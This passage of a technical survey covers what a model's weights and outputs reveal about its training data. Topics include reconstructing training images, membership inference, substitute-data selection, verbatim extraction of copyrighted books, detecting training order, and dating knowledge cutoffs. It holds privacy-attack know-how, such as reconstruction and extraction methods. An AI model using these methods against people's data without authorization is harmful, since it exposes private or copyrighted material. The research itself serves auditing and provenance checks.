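|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.449 | 0.181 | 0.585 |
| 100 | 0.623 | 0.149 | 0.698 |
| 500 | 0.234 | 0.137 | 0.613 |
| 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.419 |

SGD came close to Muon with 100 images but not with 500. It also nearly matched Muon (0.417 against 0.423) in a network whose layers narrowed from 1,000 to 500 to 100 neurons. The ranking of Muon and SGD therefore depends on the size of the network and the dataset. Adam's low leakage looks more robust, since Adam ranked last in every test.

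In the "Muon" networks, Muon trained only the matrix between the two hidden layers, and SGD trained the input and output layers, which hold three quarters of the weights. Adam's condition assumes that the constant ε in its update rule is negligible, and Adam behaves more like SGD when ε dominates. Habani and colleagues give evidence that Adam resists the attacks they tried, but no formal guarantee of privacy.

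Reconstruction scores from different papers aren't comparable. Buzaglo and colleagues found 40 images scoring above 0.4 in an SGD network, and Habani and colleagues report an average of 0.229 over the best 30 for a similar network, but the two groups match candidates to training images in different ways.

The attacker in these experiments knows which optimizer trained the network. Someone who knew the training data but not the optimizer could compute the gradients and check which optimizer's condition the weights come closest to meeting.

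### Testing candidates instead of inventing them

*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation for membership inference, which means determining whether a particular example was in the training data. It starts with a pool of real images that includes at least some of the training data and solves only for the coefficients. Images with large coefficients are probably training images.

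Picking out the training images from a fixed pool of candidates is much easier than reconstructing them. With the images fixed, the equation is linear in the coefficients, and it has only one solution if there are fewer candidates than weights and the candidates' gradients are independent. The attack can't return merged or split images because the pool doesn't contain any. The best rival methods train many copies of the target network to learn how it responds to examples that were and weren't in its training data, which requires knowing the original training settings. When Golbari and colleagues withheld those settings, the rival methods got much worse, but Golbari's method was unaffected. It was competitive when the pool contained only 10% of the training data, and better than the others when the pool contained most of it.

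A small coefficient is weak evidence that an image wasn't in the training data, since examples far from the margin should have coefficients near zero even if the network trained on them.

### Substitute data for a fine-tuned language model

The image attacks adjust each pixel a little at a time. Text doesn't allow this, because there is no token slightly different from "cat" in the way that one shade of grey is slightly different from another. Morris and colleagues therefore search a large public collection of documents for ones that would explain the change from a base model to its fine-tuned version. Their method, SELECT, has three steps:

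1. Use the fine-tuned model to label each document, for example as sports news or business news.
2. Compute the step that training on each document would cause in the base model's last layer, and compress it to 4,096 numbers.
3. Add documents to a set one at a time, so that their combined step points from the base weights towards the fine-tuned weights.

The third step matters because the documents that match best individually tend to be alike. Suppose fine-tuning moved two weights by (1, 1), and training on each of three documents would move them by (1, 0.2), (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8). The first two documents each match the direction of (1, 1) better than the third does, but together they give (1.9, 0.4), which points in a quite different direction. The first and third together give (1.1, 1.0), which is very close to (1, 1). SELECT also repeats the comparison at points on the straight line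 between the two models, which it uses in place of the missing intermediate checkpoints.

Morris and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 models fine-tuned to sort texts into categories. SELECT picked 1,000 passages from 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which were in the real fine-tuning data. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on the selection:

| Task | Random passages | SELECT | Real fine-tuning data |
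|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, 14 categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, positive or negative review | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

They also tested SELECT on a three-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on web documents. Perplexity was 3.3 with random documents, 2.3 with SELECT, and 2.0 with the real data. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones.

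These results show that the weights contain enough information to find useful substitutes for the training data, but the substitutes were only slightly closer to the real texts than random passages were. On AG News, the distance from the real texts was 1.11 for random passages and 1.07 for the texts chosen by SELECT. For the Llama model, the distance hardly changed, from 1.331 to 1.329. In a separate check on AG News, replacing all the chosen texts with real ones reduced the distance to 0.685.

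The result also depends on the pool. For AG News, accuracy was only 36% with a pool of film reviews, compared with 79% with Wikipedia passages. If the pool contains the real data, SELECT does better as their share rises, but so would random picks.

Morris and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the optimizer, but a wrong guess did little harm. When the target was trained with Adam, for example, perplexity was 2.15 if the attacker also used Adam and 2.38 if the attacker used SGD. The target's own optimizer mattered slightly more. Across the attacker's choices, perplexity was between 1.97 and 2.12 for targets trained with SGD, which leaked most, and between 2.44 and 2.73 for those trained with AdamW, which leaked least. Random selection never did better than 3.39, and SELECT worked in every case, unlike the image attack on Adam.

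### Estimating the mix of topics

*WARP* has the more modest aim of estimating the proportions of different kinds of text in the fine-tuning data. Like SELECT, it interpolates between the base and fine-tuned weights, using 15 points. At each point, it measures how well the training step for each of 2,500 labelled examples lines up with the direction toward the fine-tuned model, then averages the results by topic. A topic that made up much of the fine-tuning data should line up better. Either a simple formula or a small neural network trained on fine-tunes with known proportions can turn these averages into proportions.

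The experiments used two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, four text datasets, and 40 random mixtures of the categories in each dataset. The score is the average error in the estimated proportion of each category. If the real proportions were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a guess of 25% for each would be off by 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, for an average error of 10 points, or 0.10.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
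|---|---|---|
| Guess equal proportions | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Test each example for membership and count | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| *WARP* with the simple formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| *WARP* with the trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| *WARP* with the trained network and real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |

Interpolated checkpoints worked better than real ones, perhaps because real training paths are noisy. An examiner may therefore lose little by not having the training record.

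Some failures don't show in the averages. On GPT-2, counting members had an error of 0.091 for Yelp reviews, compared with 0.129 for *WARP*. For the ten categories of Yahoo questions, *WARP* had an error of 0.064, compared with 0.069 for assuming equal proportions, so using the weights barely improved the estimate. The "topics" were just each dataset's labels, which for Yelp were star ratings. Fine-tuning a large model involves several stages and dozens of sources, and *WARP* leaves that case to future work.

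### Text that a model can recite

Some text leaves a much stronger trace. A language model can store a passage so precisely that, given the beginning, it produces the rest word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used for training.

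They split each book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens. For each window, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This requires no text generation, because the probability of the continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 50% would produce all 50 about once in a million billion attempts. At 90% per token, it would do so about once in 200. They counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1%, which takes an average of about 87% per token.

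By this measure, most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. When Cooper and colleagues gave it only the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly exact copy of the entire book.

These models simply continued a text. Models trained as chatbots are less likely to recite their training data, but more training can bring the recitation back. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT and it then produced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its original training data. Anyone who has a model's weights can try the same kind of fine-tuning.

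The length of the match matters. The usual standard is at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and Cooper criticizes a 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, for departing from it. Its researchers fine-tuned three leading models on one writer's books, gave them detailed summaries of passages from other books, and reported that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper objects to how they counted:

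- A match needed only five words in a row, such as "two cups on the table".
- The models wrote 100 versions of each passage, about 100 times as much text as the book contains, and a match anywhere in the book counted.
- The summaries often contained phrases from the book, so the prompt could leak the text that the model was supposed to remember.
- There was no control experiment to show how many matches would occur by chance.

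A suitable control would be a book published after the model's training ended. If the same procedure "recovered" 60% of a book that the model couldn't have seen, a result of 85% would be much weaker evidence of memorization. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, are genuine, and thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal a great deal of memorized text.

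A long match between a model's output and a text is evidence that the model was trained on that text only if the match would be unlikely otherwise. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) cites a 2025 paper titled "Language models may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on". A model could continue a multiplication table or a list of consecutive dates for hundreds of tokens without having seen that particular table or list. Reproducing a page of a novel is better evidence, because no simple rule determines which words come next.

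Extraction is also a demanding test, since a model may learn from a text without being able to recite it. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, to detect and reconstruct training data. The method did better than passive membership tests at every stage of training, which suggests that the weights contain more information about the training data than earlier methods had found.

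### What an attacker needs

Every method relies on something besides the final weights:

| Method | What the attacker must also have or know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Haim and colleagues | Architecture, valid range of the inputs, upper limit on the number of examples | Approximate images near the margin |
| Habani and colleagues | Architecture and optimizer | Approximate images near the margin |
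| Golbari and colleagues | A pool that contains some of the training data | A membership score for each candidate |
| Morris and colleagues | Base model and a large pool of related text | Useful substitute documents |
| *WARP* | Base model, the list of topics and labelled examples from the same source | Topic proportions |
| Cooper and colleagues | The text in question | Whether the model can recite it |

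The first two need the least information about the data, but they work only on small networks trained almost to zero loss. The others start from data the attacker already has and test it against the weights, so they can miss a text that nobody thinks to test.

### One text or the whole corpus

Ahmed separates membership inference from property inference, which estimates features of the training data as a whole. Extraction is a kind of membership inference, while *WARP* does property inference, and success at one doesn't imply success at the other.

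A model is vastly more likely to recite a page of a novel if it trained on that text than if it didn't. It might have learned the page from a pirated copy, a licensed one or long quotations on websites, so the recitation doesn't identify the dataset. It also doesn't show when in training the model saw the text, a question covered in "Experiments on the order of training data".

Failure to extract a text is much weaker evidence. Suppose a model was trained on all 200 books in a test and can recite 10 of them. Extraction then fails for 95% of the books in the training data and close to 100% of books outside it. The likelihood ratio is about 0.95, so a failure barely changes the odds that the developer used the book.

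An examiner can't estimate the size or contents of a training corpus by counting the texts a model recites. If a model recites 10 of 200 books tested, the developer may have trained it on all 200, of which it memorized 5%, or on only 20, of which it memorized half. A book of 100,000 tokens is about one part in 155 million of the 15.5 trillion tokens used to train Kimi K2, so even a perfect copy of it reveals almost nothing about the rest.

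## Experiments on the order of training data

Language models fit text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training, so the final weights contain information about the order of the data. Someone who already knows the order can check with great confidence whether a finished model was trained in that order. Working out an unknown order is much harder. Even a known order usually gives no information about calendar dates, because developers shuffle their data before training.

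### Why late examples stand out

Each training step moves the weights so as to lower the loss on its own batch. Later steps do the same for other batches, and some of their changes happen to raise the loss on the earlier batch again. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, split the effect of an AdamW update on the loss for a given text into three factors:

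change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of the update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the text responds to changes in the weights. Alignment is 1 if the update moves the weights in the direction that lowers this loss fastest, and −1 if it moves them in the opposite direction. As an invented example, suppose the sensitivity is 2, and the update from training on the text has size 0.01 and alignment 0.3. The loss on the text falls by 2 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.006. If every later update has the same size and an alignment of −0.001, each raises the loss by 0.00002, and 300 of them cancel the gain.

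Eichin and colleagues measured these quantities in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published the training data, its order and many intermediate checkpoints. In the one-billion-parameter model, texts that the model never memorized had an alignment of about 0.18 with their own updates, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized texts that appeared more than five times in the data. Other data and weight decay kept overwriting these repeated texts, while for the rest the overwriting averaged out to roughly zero. Each group had only 32 texts, and the researchers had to simulate the updates because Pythia's developers didn't release the optimizer's running averages. But if the result holds generally, ordinary documents that appear once should gain only a faint advantage from coming late in training.

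Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained six one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into a different quarter or half of each run. Only the timing differed between these runs, so any difference in memorization can be attributed to it. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it had memorized more of them than a model trained on the same texts throughout the run.

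*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reports that models absorb text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training, even though memorization scores spike at the end. Eichin and colleagues found that by step 10,000 of about 143,000, the one-billion-parameter Pythia could predict more than 80% of the tokens in texts it would eventually memorize. A passage that a model recites perfectly may therefore have appeared at any point in training.

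The effect is also too noisy to show when in training a model saw a particular document. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used 128 reference models to run a membership inference attack on a 140-million-parameter model trained on about seven million examples. The attack identified examples from late in training more reliably, but its success rate varied by more than 15% between examples from the same step, and for many examples it was close to chance.

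### Checking a declared training record

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, used recency to test whether a developer's account of a training run was true. The developer gives an inspector the data in order, the training code and a series of intermediate checkpoints, so that the inspector can confirm the account without repeating the whole run.

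They scored how well a checkpoint had memorized a text d by comparing its loss with the average loss on held-out text:

memorization of d = average held-out loss − loss on d

Suppose the held-out loss is 3.50 at checkpoint 6 and 3.48 at checkpoint 7, and the developer says the model trained on a certain segment of the data between the two. If the loss on that segment falls from 3.49 to 3.43, its memorization score rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The inspector looks for this increase of 0.04.

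Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the score for each segment was highest at the checkpoint saved immediately after training on it, then gradually declined. An inspector can use this pattern to test the declared order. The inspector finds the median jump in score for texts from the whole training set, then counts how many texts from the declared segment have a larger jump. If the declared order is false, about half should exceed the median. If 560 out of 1,000 do, the probability of at least that many by chance is about 1 in 12,000.

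The new tests needed to sample only 1% of the data and took about 1.3% as much computation as the training run. They exposed fake checkpoints that the researchers had made by averaging two real ones. They couldn't detect data that the developer hadn't declared, because the inspector doesn't have those texts to test. Detecting it requires retraining some segments of the run. The signal weakened towards the end of training, as the learning rate fell. It had almost disappeared by the last checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, but was still clear in the one-billion-parameter model.

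This method relies on checkpoints. Someone with only the final weights can't measure a jump, because they have no earlier copy to compare with. The final weights reflect only the part of each segment's advantage that survived the rest of training.

### Testing a finished model against a known order

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, showed that this remainder is large enough to detect. A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has scraped clean and reused, on which traces of the old writing survive. They wanted a developer to be able to prove that someone else's model derives from the developer's own. The test works as follows:

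1. Draw a random sample of texts from the original training run and note when each one appeared.
2. Get the log-likelihood that the suspect model gives each text, which is the logarithm of its probability.
3. Subtract the log-likelihood under an unrelated reference model, since some texts are easier to predict than others.
4. Rank the texts by this difference and by their position in training, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.
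5. Compute the p-value, which is the probability that a random order would give a correlation at least this high.

Here is an example with five texts and invented log-likelihoods per token:

| Position in training | Suspect model | Reference model | Difference | Rank of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.10 | −3.05 | −0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | −2.40 | −2.43 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 3 | −3.60 | −3.58 | −0.02 | 2 |
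| 4 | −2.90 | −2.95 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 5 | −3.30 | −3.38 | 0.08 | 5 |

The Spearman rank correlation for n texts is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where d is the gap between a text's two ranks. (This ρ has nothing to do with Muon's scaling constant.) The gaps here are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders of five texts, five give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so the p-value is 5/120, or about 0.04. Ranking the texts by the suspect model's log-likelihoods alone would give a correlation of −0.3, because the third text is hard to predict and the second is easy.

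The p-value needs no assumptions about the texts or about how the suspect model works. The developer shuffled the data at random, so every order was equally likely, and a model unconnected with the training run can't depend on which order was used.

Real correlations are usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. A correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of about 0.16 over 10,000 texts, which is practically no evidence, and about 10⁻²³ over a million.

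### Results on released models

Kuditipudi and colleagues ran the test on models from Pythia and OLMo, another family with published data. The models' training sets ranged from 300 billion to 4 trillion tokens. They then tested 41 fine-tuned versions released by the original developers and others. They used 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens for Pythia and a million for most OLMo models. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for 25 of the 29 Pythia fine-tunes and below 10⁻⁴ for all 12 OLMo fine-tunes. Six models trained on other data or in another order all had p-values above 0.1.

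The size of the model mattered, as these p-values for models trained on Pythia's original data show:

| | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴² |
| Fine-tuned on assistant conversations | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹²⁵ |
| Fine-tuned on Tulu instruction data | 0.33 | 5 × 10⁻²⁷ |

All four Pythia exceptions were based on the 1.4-billion-parameter model. In the three that escaped most clearly, fine-tuning had raised the loss on pretraining text from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6, so they typically gave the correct next token at most a quarter of the probability that the base model gave it. "Which marks a deliberate evader can remove cheaply" covers whether a developer could erase the order with less damage to the model.

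The effect of data order also remained detectable after much more pretraining. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 140,000 against the order of its training data up to step 70,000, and obtained a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. For a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, testing against the order of the first pass over the data still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ after training on another 544 billion tokens.

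The test showed that the documentation of a widely used 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was almost certainly wrong. The developers had labelled the model as trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but the test gave a p-value of 0.91 for the order of that data and about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the order of the original data.

However, a match identifies a data order, not a particular model. Pythia models of several sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, and the test matched each of them to that order. As with a shared random seed, a developer who wants to prove that one model descends from another still has to rule out a separate training run that used the same order.

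The result also depends on the choice of reference model. In one comparison with 20 million tokens, the p-value for a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model was 0.21 with no reference model, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a Pythia model of the same size that had seen almost the same data in another order. Developers can train such a reference for their own models, but outsiders rarely have one.

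### When only generated text is available

Some services return text without probabilities, so Kuditipudi and colleagues gave an OLMo model the first 16 tokens of each of three million training texts and checked whether it produced the correct next token. The p-value was 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ with one attempt per text and 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ with four. They estimated that a similar test of a commercial model such as GPT-4.1 mini would have cost about $180 at May 2025 prices.

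Identifying a model from text that someone else has already generated, such as social media posts, is harder. One approach counts how many phrases in the text also appear in each training batch and checks whether later batches have more matches. For a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia checkpoint, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.00026 with 19.2 million. After 43,000 more training steps, it was 0.29 even with 19.2 million tokens.

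Another approach repeats the last part of the original training run with the data reshuffled, then tests whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. With two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014. The p-values varied widely, with the middle half between about 10⁻⁶ and 0.06. In much smaller models, the method failed once the suspect had fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as the original run used.

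### Forged orders

The p-value is valid only if the order came from a random shuffle the developer did before training. A dishonest developer who wanted to claim a rival's model could collect some texts, measure their likelihood under that model, and list them from least to most likely. This invented order would match the model almost perfectly.

Choi and colleagues proposed a defence that would work here too. The developer has to derive the shuffle from a hash of the dataset, a short code that changes unpredictably if a single bit of the data changes. The developer can add one 32-bit number, which allows about 4.3 billion different orders. By trying them all, a dishonest developer could expect to find one with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ by luck. A p-value of 10⁻⁸ is therefore not convincing evidence, but no feasible search would reach 10⁻⁶⁰.

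With that safeguard, an inspector could use the test to check a declared order from the final weights alone. Like the checkpoint method, the test would miss any undeclared texts the developer had mixed in, because the declared texts would still show the right order.

### Order in a model's activations

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for traces of training order in the hidden states that a model computes for each token. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six consecutive stages on questions and answers about famous people, with each person appearing in only one stage. They replaced each name with a random code so that the model couldn't draw on what it had learned about that person in pretraining.

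After the last stage, the researchers asked the model a new kind of question, such as what a given code meant, and recorded the hidden state at the final token. They averaged these states over all the people in each stage, which gave six points. They then measured how far each point lay along the direction between the averages for stages 1 and 6. The points fell in the exact order of training in four independent runs with different codes, and the directions from these runs were roughly parallel.

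Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether the order can be detected for an individual person, which the averages don't show. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the hidden state. For people left out of the probes' training data, the probes could tell stage 1 from stage 6 with over 90% accuracy. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones.

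Perhaps the probes were just detecting familiarity, since a model might be more confident about what it learned last. The researchers tested this in several ways:

- They matched early and late examples on six statistics of the hidden states and, separately, on seven measures of the model's confidence in the next token. At eight of the last ten token positions, this lowered the probe's accuracy no more than discarding the same amount of data at random. Matching the model's confidence over longer continuations lowered it by several percentage points.
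- They trained the model again on one of the earlier stages. That stage moved to the "most recent" end, so the direction reflects the latest exposure and not the first.
- They trained one stage for 15 passes over its data instead of five, and it appeared more recent than it otherwise would have.
- They looked at codes that the model had never seen, which fell at the opposite end from the newest ones. The direction from "never seen" to "seen" also put the stages in the right order.

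The first result counts against a simple explanation based on confidence, but the last two suggest that the direction mixes recency with broader familiarity. The researchers expect that a long early stage could look more recent than a short later one. An examiner who didn't know how long each stage lasted could therefore get the order wrong.

The signal faded only partly with further training. After 30 more passes over the data from all six stages mixed together, accuracy at telling stage 1 data from stage 6 data was still about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. For a model fine-tuned on the mixture from the start, accuracy was 50%.

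Krasheninnikov and colleagues also fine-tuned a two-stage model to say which stage a code came from. It then answered correctly for about 80% of codes that weren't in this extra training. They didn't show that a model can report the stage without the extra training, so simply asking a model may not work.

### Working without the training record

The probes and the extra fine-tuning both needed examples whose training stage was known, and the correlation test needs the full training order of its sample. An outsider without this information could still rank texts by how much more likely they are under the model than under a reference model. But the higher-ranked of two random texts would be the one trained on later only about 50.3% of the time with a rank correlation of 0.01, and about 53% with a correlation of 0.1.

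Comparing large groups of texts, such as all the patents and all the news articles, would reduce the noise. But a difference between the groups could also come from how often the texts were repeated or how well the reference model handles them. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the same texts at different times, which an outsider can't do with a finished model.

The activations offer a more promising route. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a copy of a released model in stages on data about invented people, finding the recency direction, and then checking where texts from pretraining fall along it. They found that the earlier stages also fell in order along the direction from stage 5 to stage 6, but they didn't try the method on pretraining data. When they used a probe to predict the stage in which a particular training question had appeared, its accuracy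 was only about 60%, and the signal vanished after mixed training. Pretraining on shuffled data resembles that mixed training, so an examiner would probably find it easier to separate large phases, such as pretraining and fine-tuning, than to order documents within one.

### Why order rarely gives dates

Even a perfect reconstruction of the training order would show only when the model saw a text, not when someone wrote it. The p-values of Kuditipudi and colleagues rely on a random shuffle of the training data for their validity. That shuffle also removes the link between a text's position and its date, so an article from 2012 is as likely to come last as one from 2024.

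In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained small language models on invented biographies of 25,000 people whose jobs and cities changed between 2000 and 2024. Models that saw each person's records in date order answered questions about the latest period well but did poorly on earlier periods. Models that saw the same records in random order did reasonably well on every period. The date-ordered models were also easier to update. For the smallest models, changing a person's latest fact took 51 fine-tuning steps after date-ordered training, compared with 88 after random-order training.

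These differences might allow an examiner to recognize date-ordered training without the training record, although the step counts mean little without a matching shuffled model. Developers might also choose date order because it makes later updates cheaper. For models trained on shuffled data, an examiner has to infer any dates from the facts the models have learned (see "Dating released language models by what they know").

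## Dating released language models by what they know

A language model that knows about an event must have been trained at least partly after it happened. Developers usually publish a declared cutoff, the date at which they say the training data ends. An outsider can compare it with the effective cutoff, the date at which the model's knowledge of a subject runs out. Some methods for doing this require only query access to the model.

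A model's knowledge of an event is much stronger evidence about its training data than its ignorance of one. For example, a gunman killed the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, and a model that can name the victim almost certainly learned from something written after that morning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model whose data covered the killing gives the name 70% of the time, and a model whose data stopped earlier guesses it 1% of the time. A right answer then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.01 = 70 in favour of coverage, while a wrong answer has a ratio of only 0.99/0.30 = 3.3 against it.

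Asking more questions helps less than it seems to. Ten wrong answers would give a ratio of about 150,000 if the errors were independent, but a model often gets all ten wrong for the same reason. It may be too small to remember much news, its training data may cover that month thinly, or fine-tuning may have taught it to refuse.

A right answer is also weaker evidence if the model could have guessed it. If a question asks which of two tennis players won a match, a right answer has a likelihood ratio of at most 2, because a model that doesn't know the result can guess correctly half the time.

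### Perplexity on dated versions of a page

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the distinction between reported and effective cutoffs and a way to measure the second. It relies on perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

1. Take 5,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia articles and collect a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
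2. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and average the rest.
4. Take the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

For models trained on the Pile, an open dataset, the minimum was in March 2020, the date of the dataset's Wikipedia copy. The Pile's makers had given that copy triple weight. RedPajama's minimum was in mid-2019, although its training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

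Cheng and colleagues searched the training data to find out why. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions from before 2023. Much of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, whose 2023 collections contain versions of articles dating back to 2016. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss many. One dataset contained two copies of an article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in the numbering of the references, and RedPajama's data contained ten copies of an article on the actor Adam Sandler.

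Perplexity dating finds the most common date of the training text, whereas a declared cutoff gives the date of the newest text. The two agree only when the newest copies of the text are also the most common, as in the Pile.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, compared perplexity dates with the known cutoffs of 13 base models. The perplexity date was too early for every model, by 2.71 years on average and by more than five years for the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

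Their own test uses verb tense. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model should continue with "was". They try each year in turn and take as their estimate the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" together are more likely than "was" and "were". The average error was 0.85 years. Adding a month to the prompt reduced it to 0.75 years, but dated the larger OLMo 2 model to January 2029.

### Questions about dated news

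Both of these tests need the model's probabilities. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, need only its answers:

1. Collect about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, and have a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them.
2. Keep the 1,713 questions, about seven a week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke. This excludes scheduled events, such as the date of a religious holiday.
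3. Ask the model every question, telling it to reply "I don't know" if it doesn't.
4. Have another language model score each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one.
5. Put the scores in date order and find the points where the average changes abruptly.

The fifth step uses a changepoint algorithm, which splits the series wherever a split improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty. For example, the scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 have an average of 1, and their squared errors around it add up to 6. Splitting the series in the middle gives averages of 1.75 and 0.25 and reduces the total squared error to 1.5. The algorithm accepts this split if the penalty is below 4.5.

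The table compares the developer's date and the model's own answer with the drops that Pęzik and colleagues measured.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
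| gpt-oss-120b | mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
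| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | none | July 2024 | July 2024 |

The column with the models' own answers is the least reliable. To find out where these answers come from, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model on instruction data in which they had shifted the years. With a shift of 200 years, the model said the current year was 2223, while the tense test still gave 2022. A model's answer about its date mostly reflects its fine-tuning examples, and a developer can easily change it.

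The measured dates depend on model size. Google gives the same cutoff for both Gemma models, but the smaller one's knowledge drops four months earlier. It scored only 0.36 out of 2 before the drop, so its score had less room to fall.

Estimated cutoffs also depend on the test. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave each model a date and asked 20 times for an economic outcome, then looked for the last month for which the model still answered that it remembered. For Llama 3.1 70B, recall collapsed at Meta's declared date of December 2023, three months after the last drop in the table. Across 15 models, the effective cutoffs fell up to eight months before the developers' dates. Jia reports no cutoff for three small models because their answers were no better than chance.

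### What a second drop may mean

Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. It refused 29% of the questions in the first period, 47% in the second and 95% in the third. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main pretraining data may have ended in early 2023, and that later training added a smaller amount of recent text.

OLMo 2 was trained in two such stages, first on a large web corpus and then on a smaller, selected mixture. From the first stage to the second, the year implied by verb tense moved from 2021 to 2023 in the one-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the seven-billion one. Because text seen late in training leaves a stronger trace (see "Experiments on the order of training data"), a small final stage can move the date a long way. GPT-3.5 Turbo's second drop, seven months after its declared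 cutoff, could have a similar cause.

This explanation is less plausible for many of the other models. Eleven models from nine developers had their first drop in the weeks of 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have ended their main corpora in the same fortnight. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the developers may share a web archive that covers later news less well. GPT-4o and Grok 3 show no drop in that month, so the questions can't have become much harder for every model.

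An examiner who finds a first drop should therefore check whether unrelated models have it too. A drop found in only one model is better evidence about that model's training.

### Measurements from late 2026

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial news for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The models answered each question three times from memory. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to accuracy by month that starts at a high level, declines in a straight line and ends at a low level. They took the first month at the low level as the cutoff, and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the questions to see how much that date varied.

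| Model | Developer's date | Measured cutoff | Middle 90% of resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
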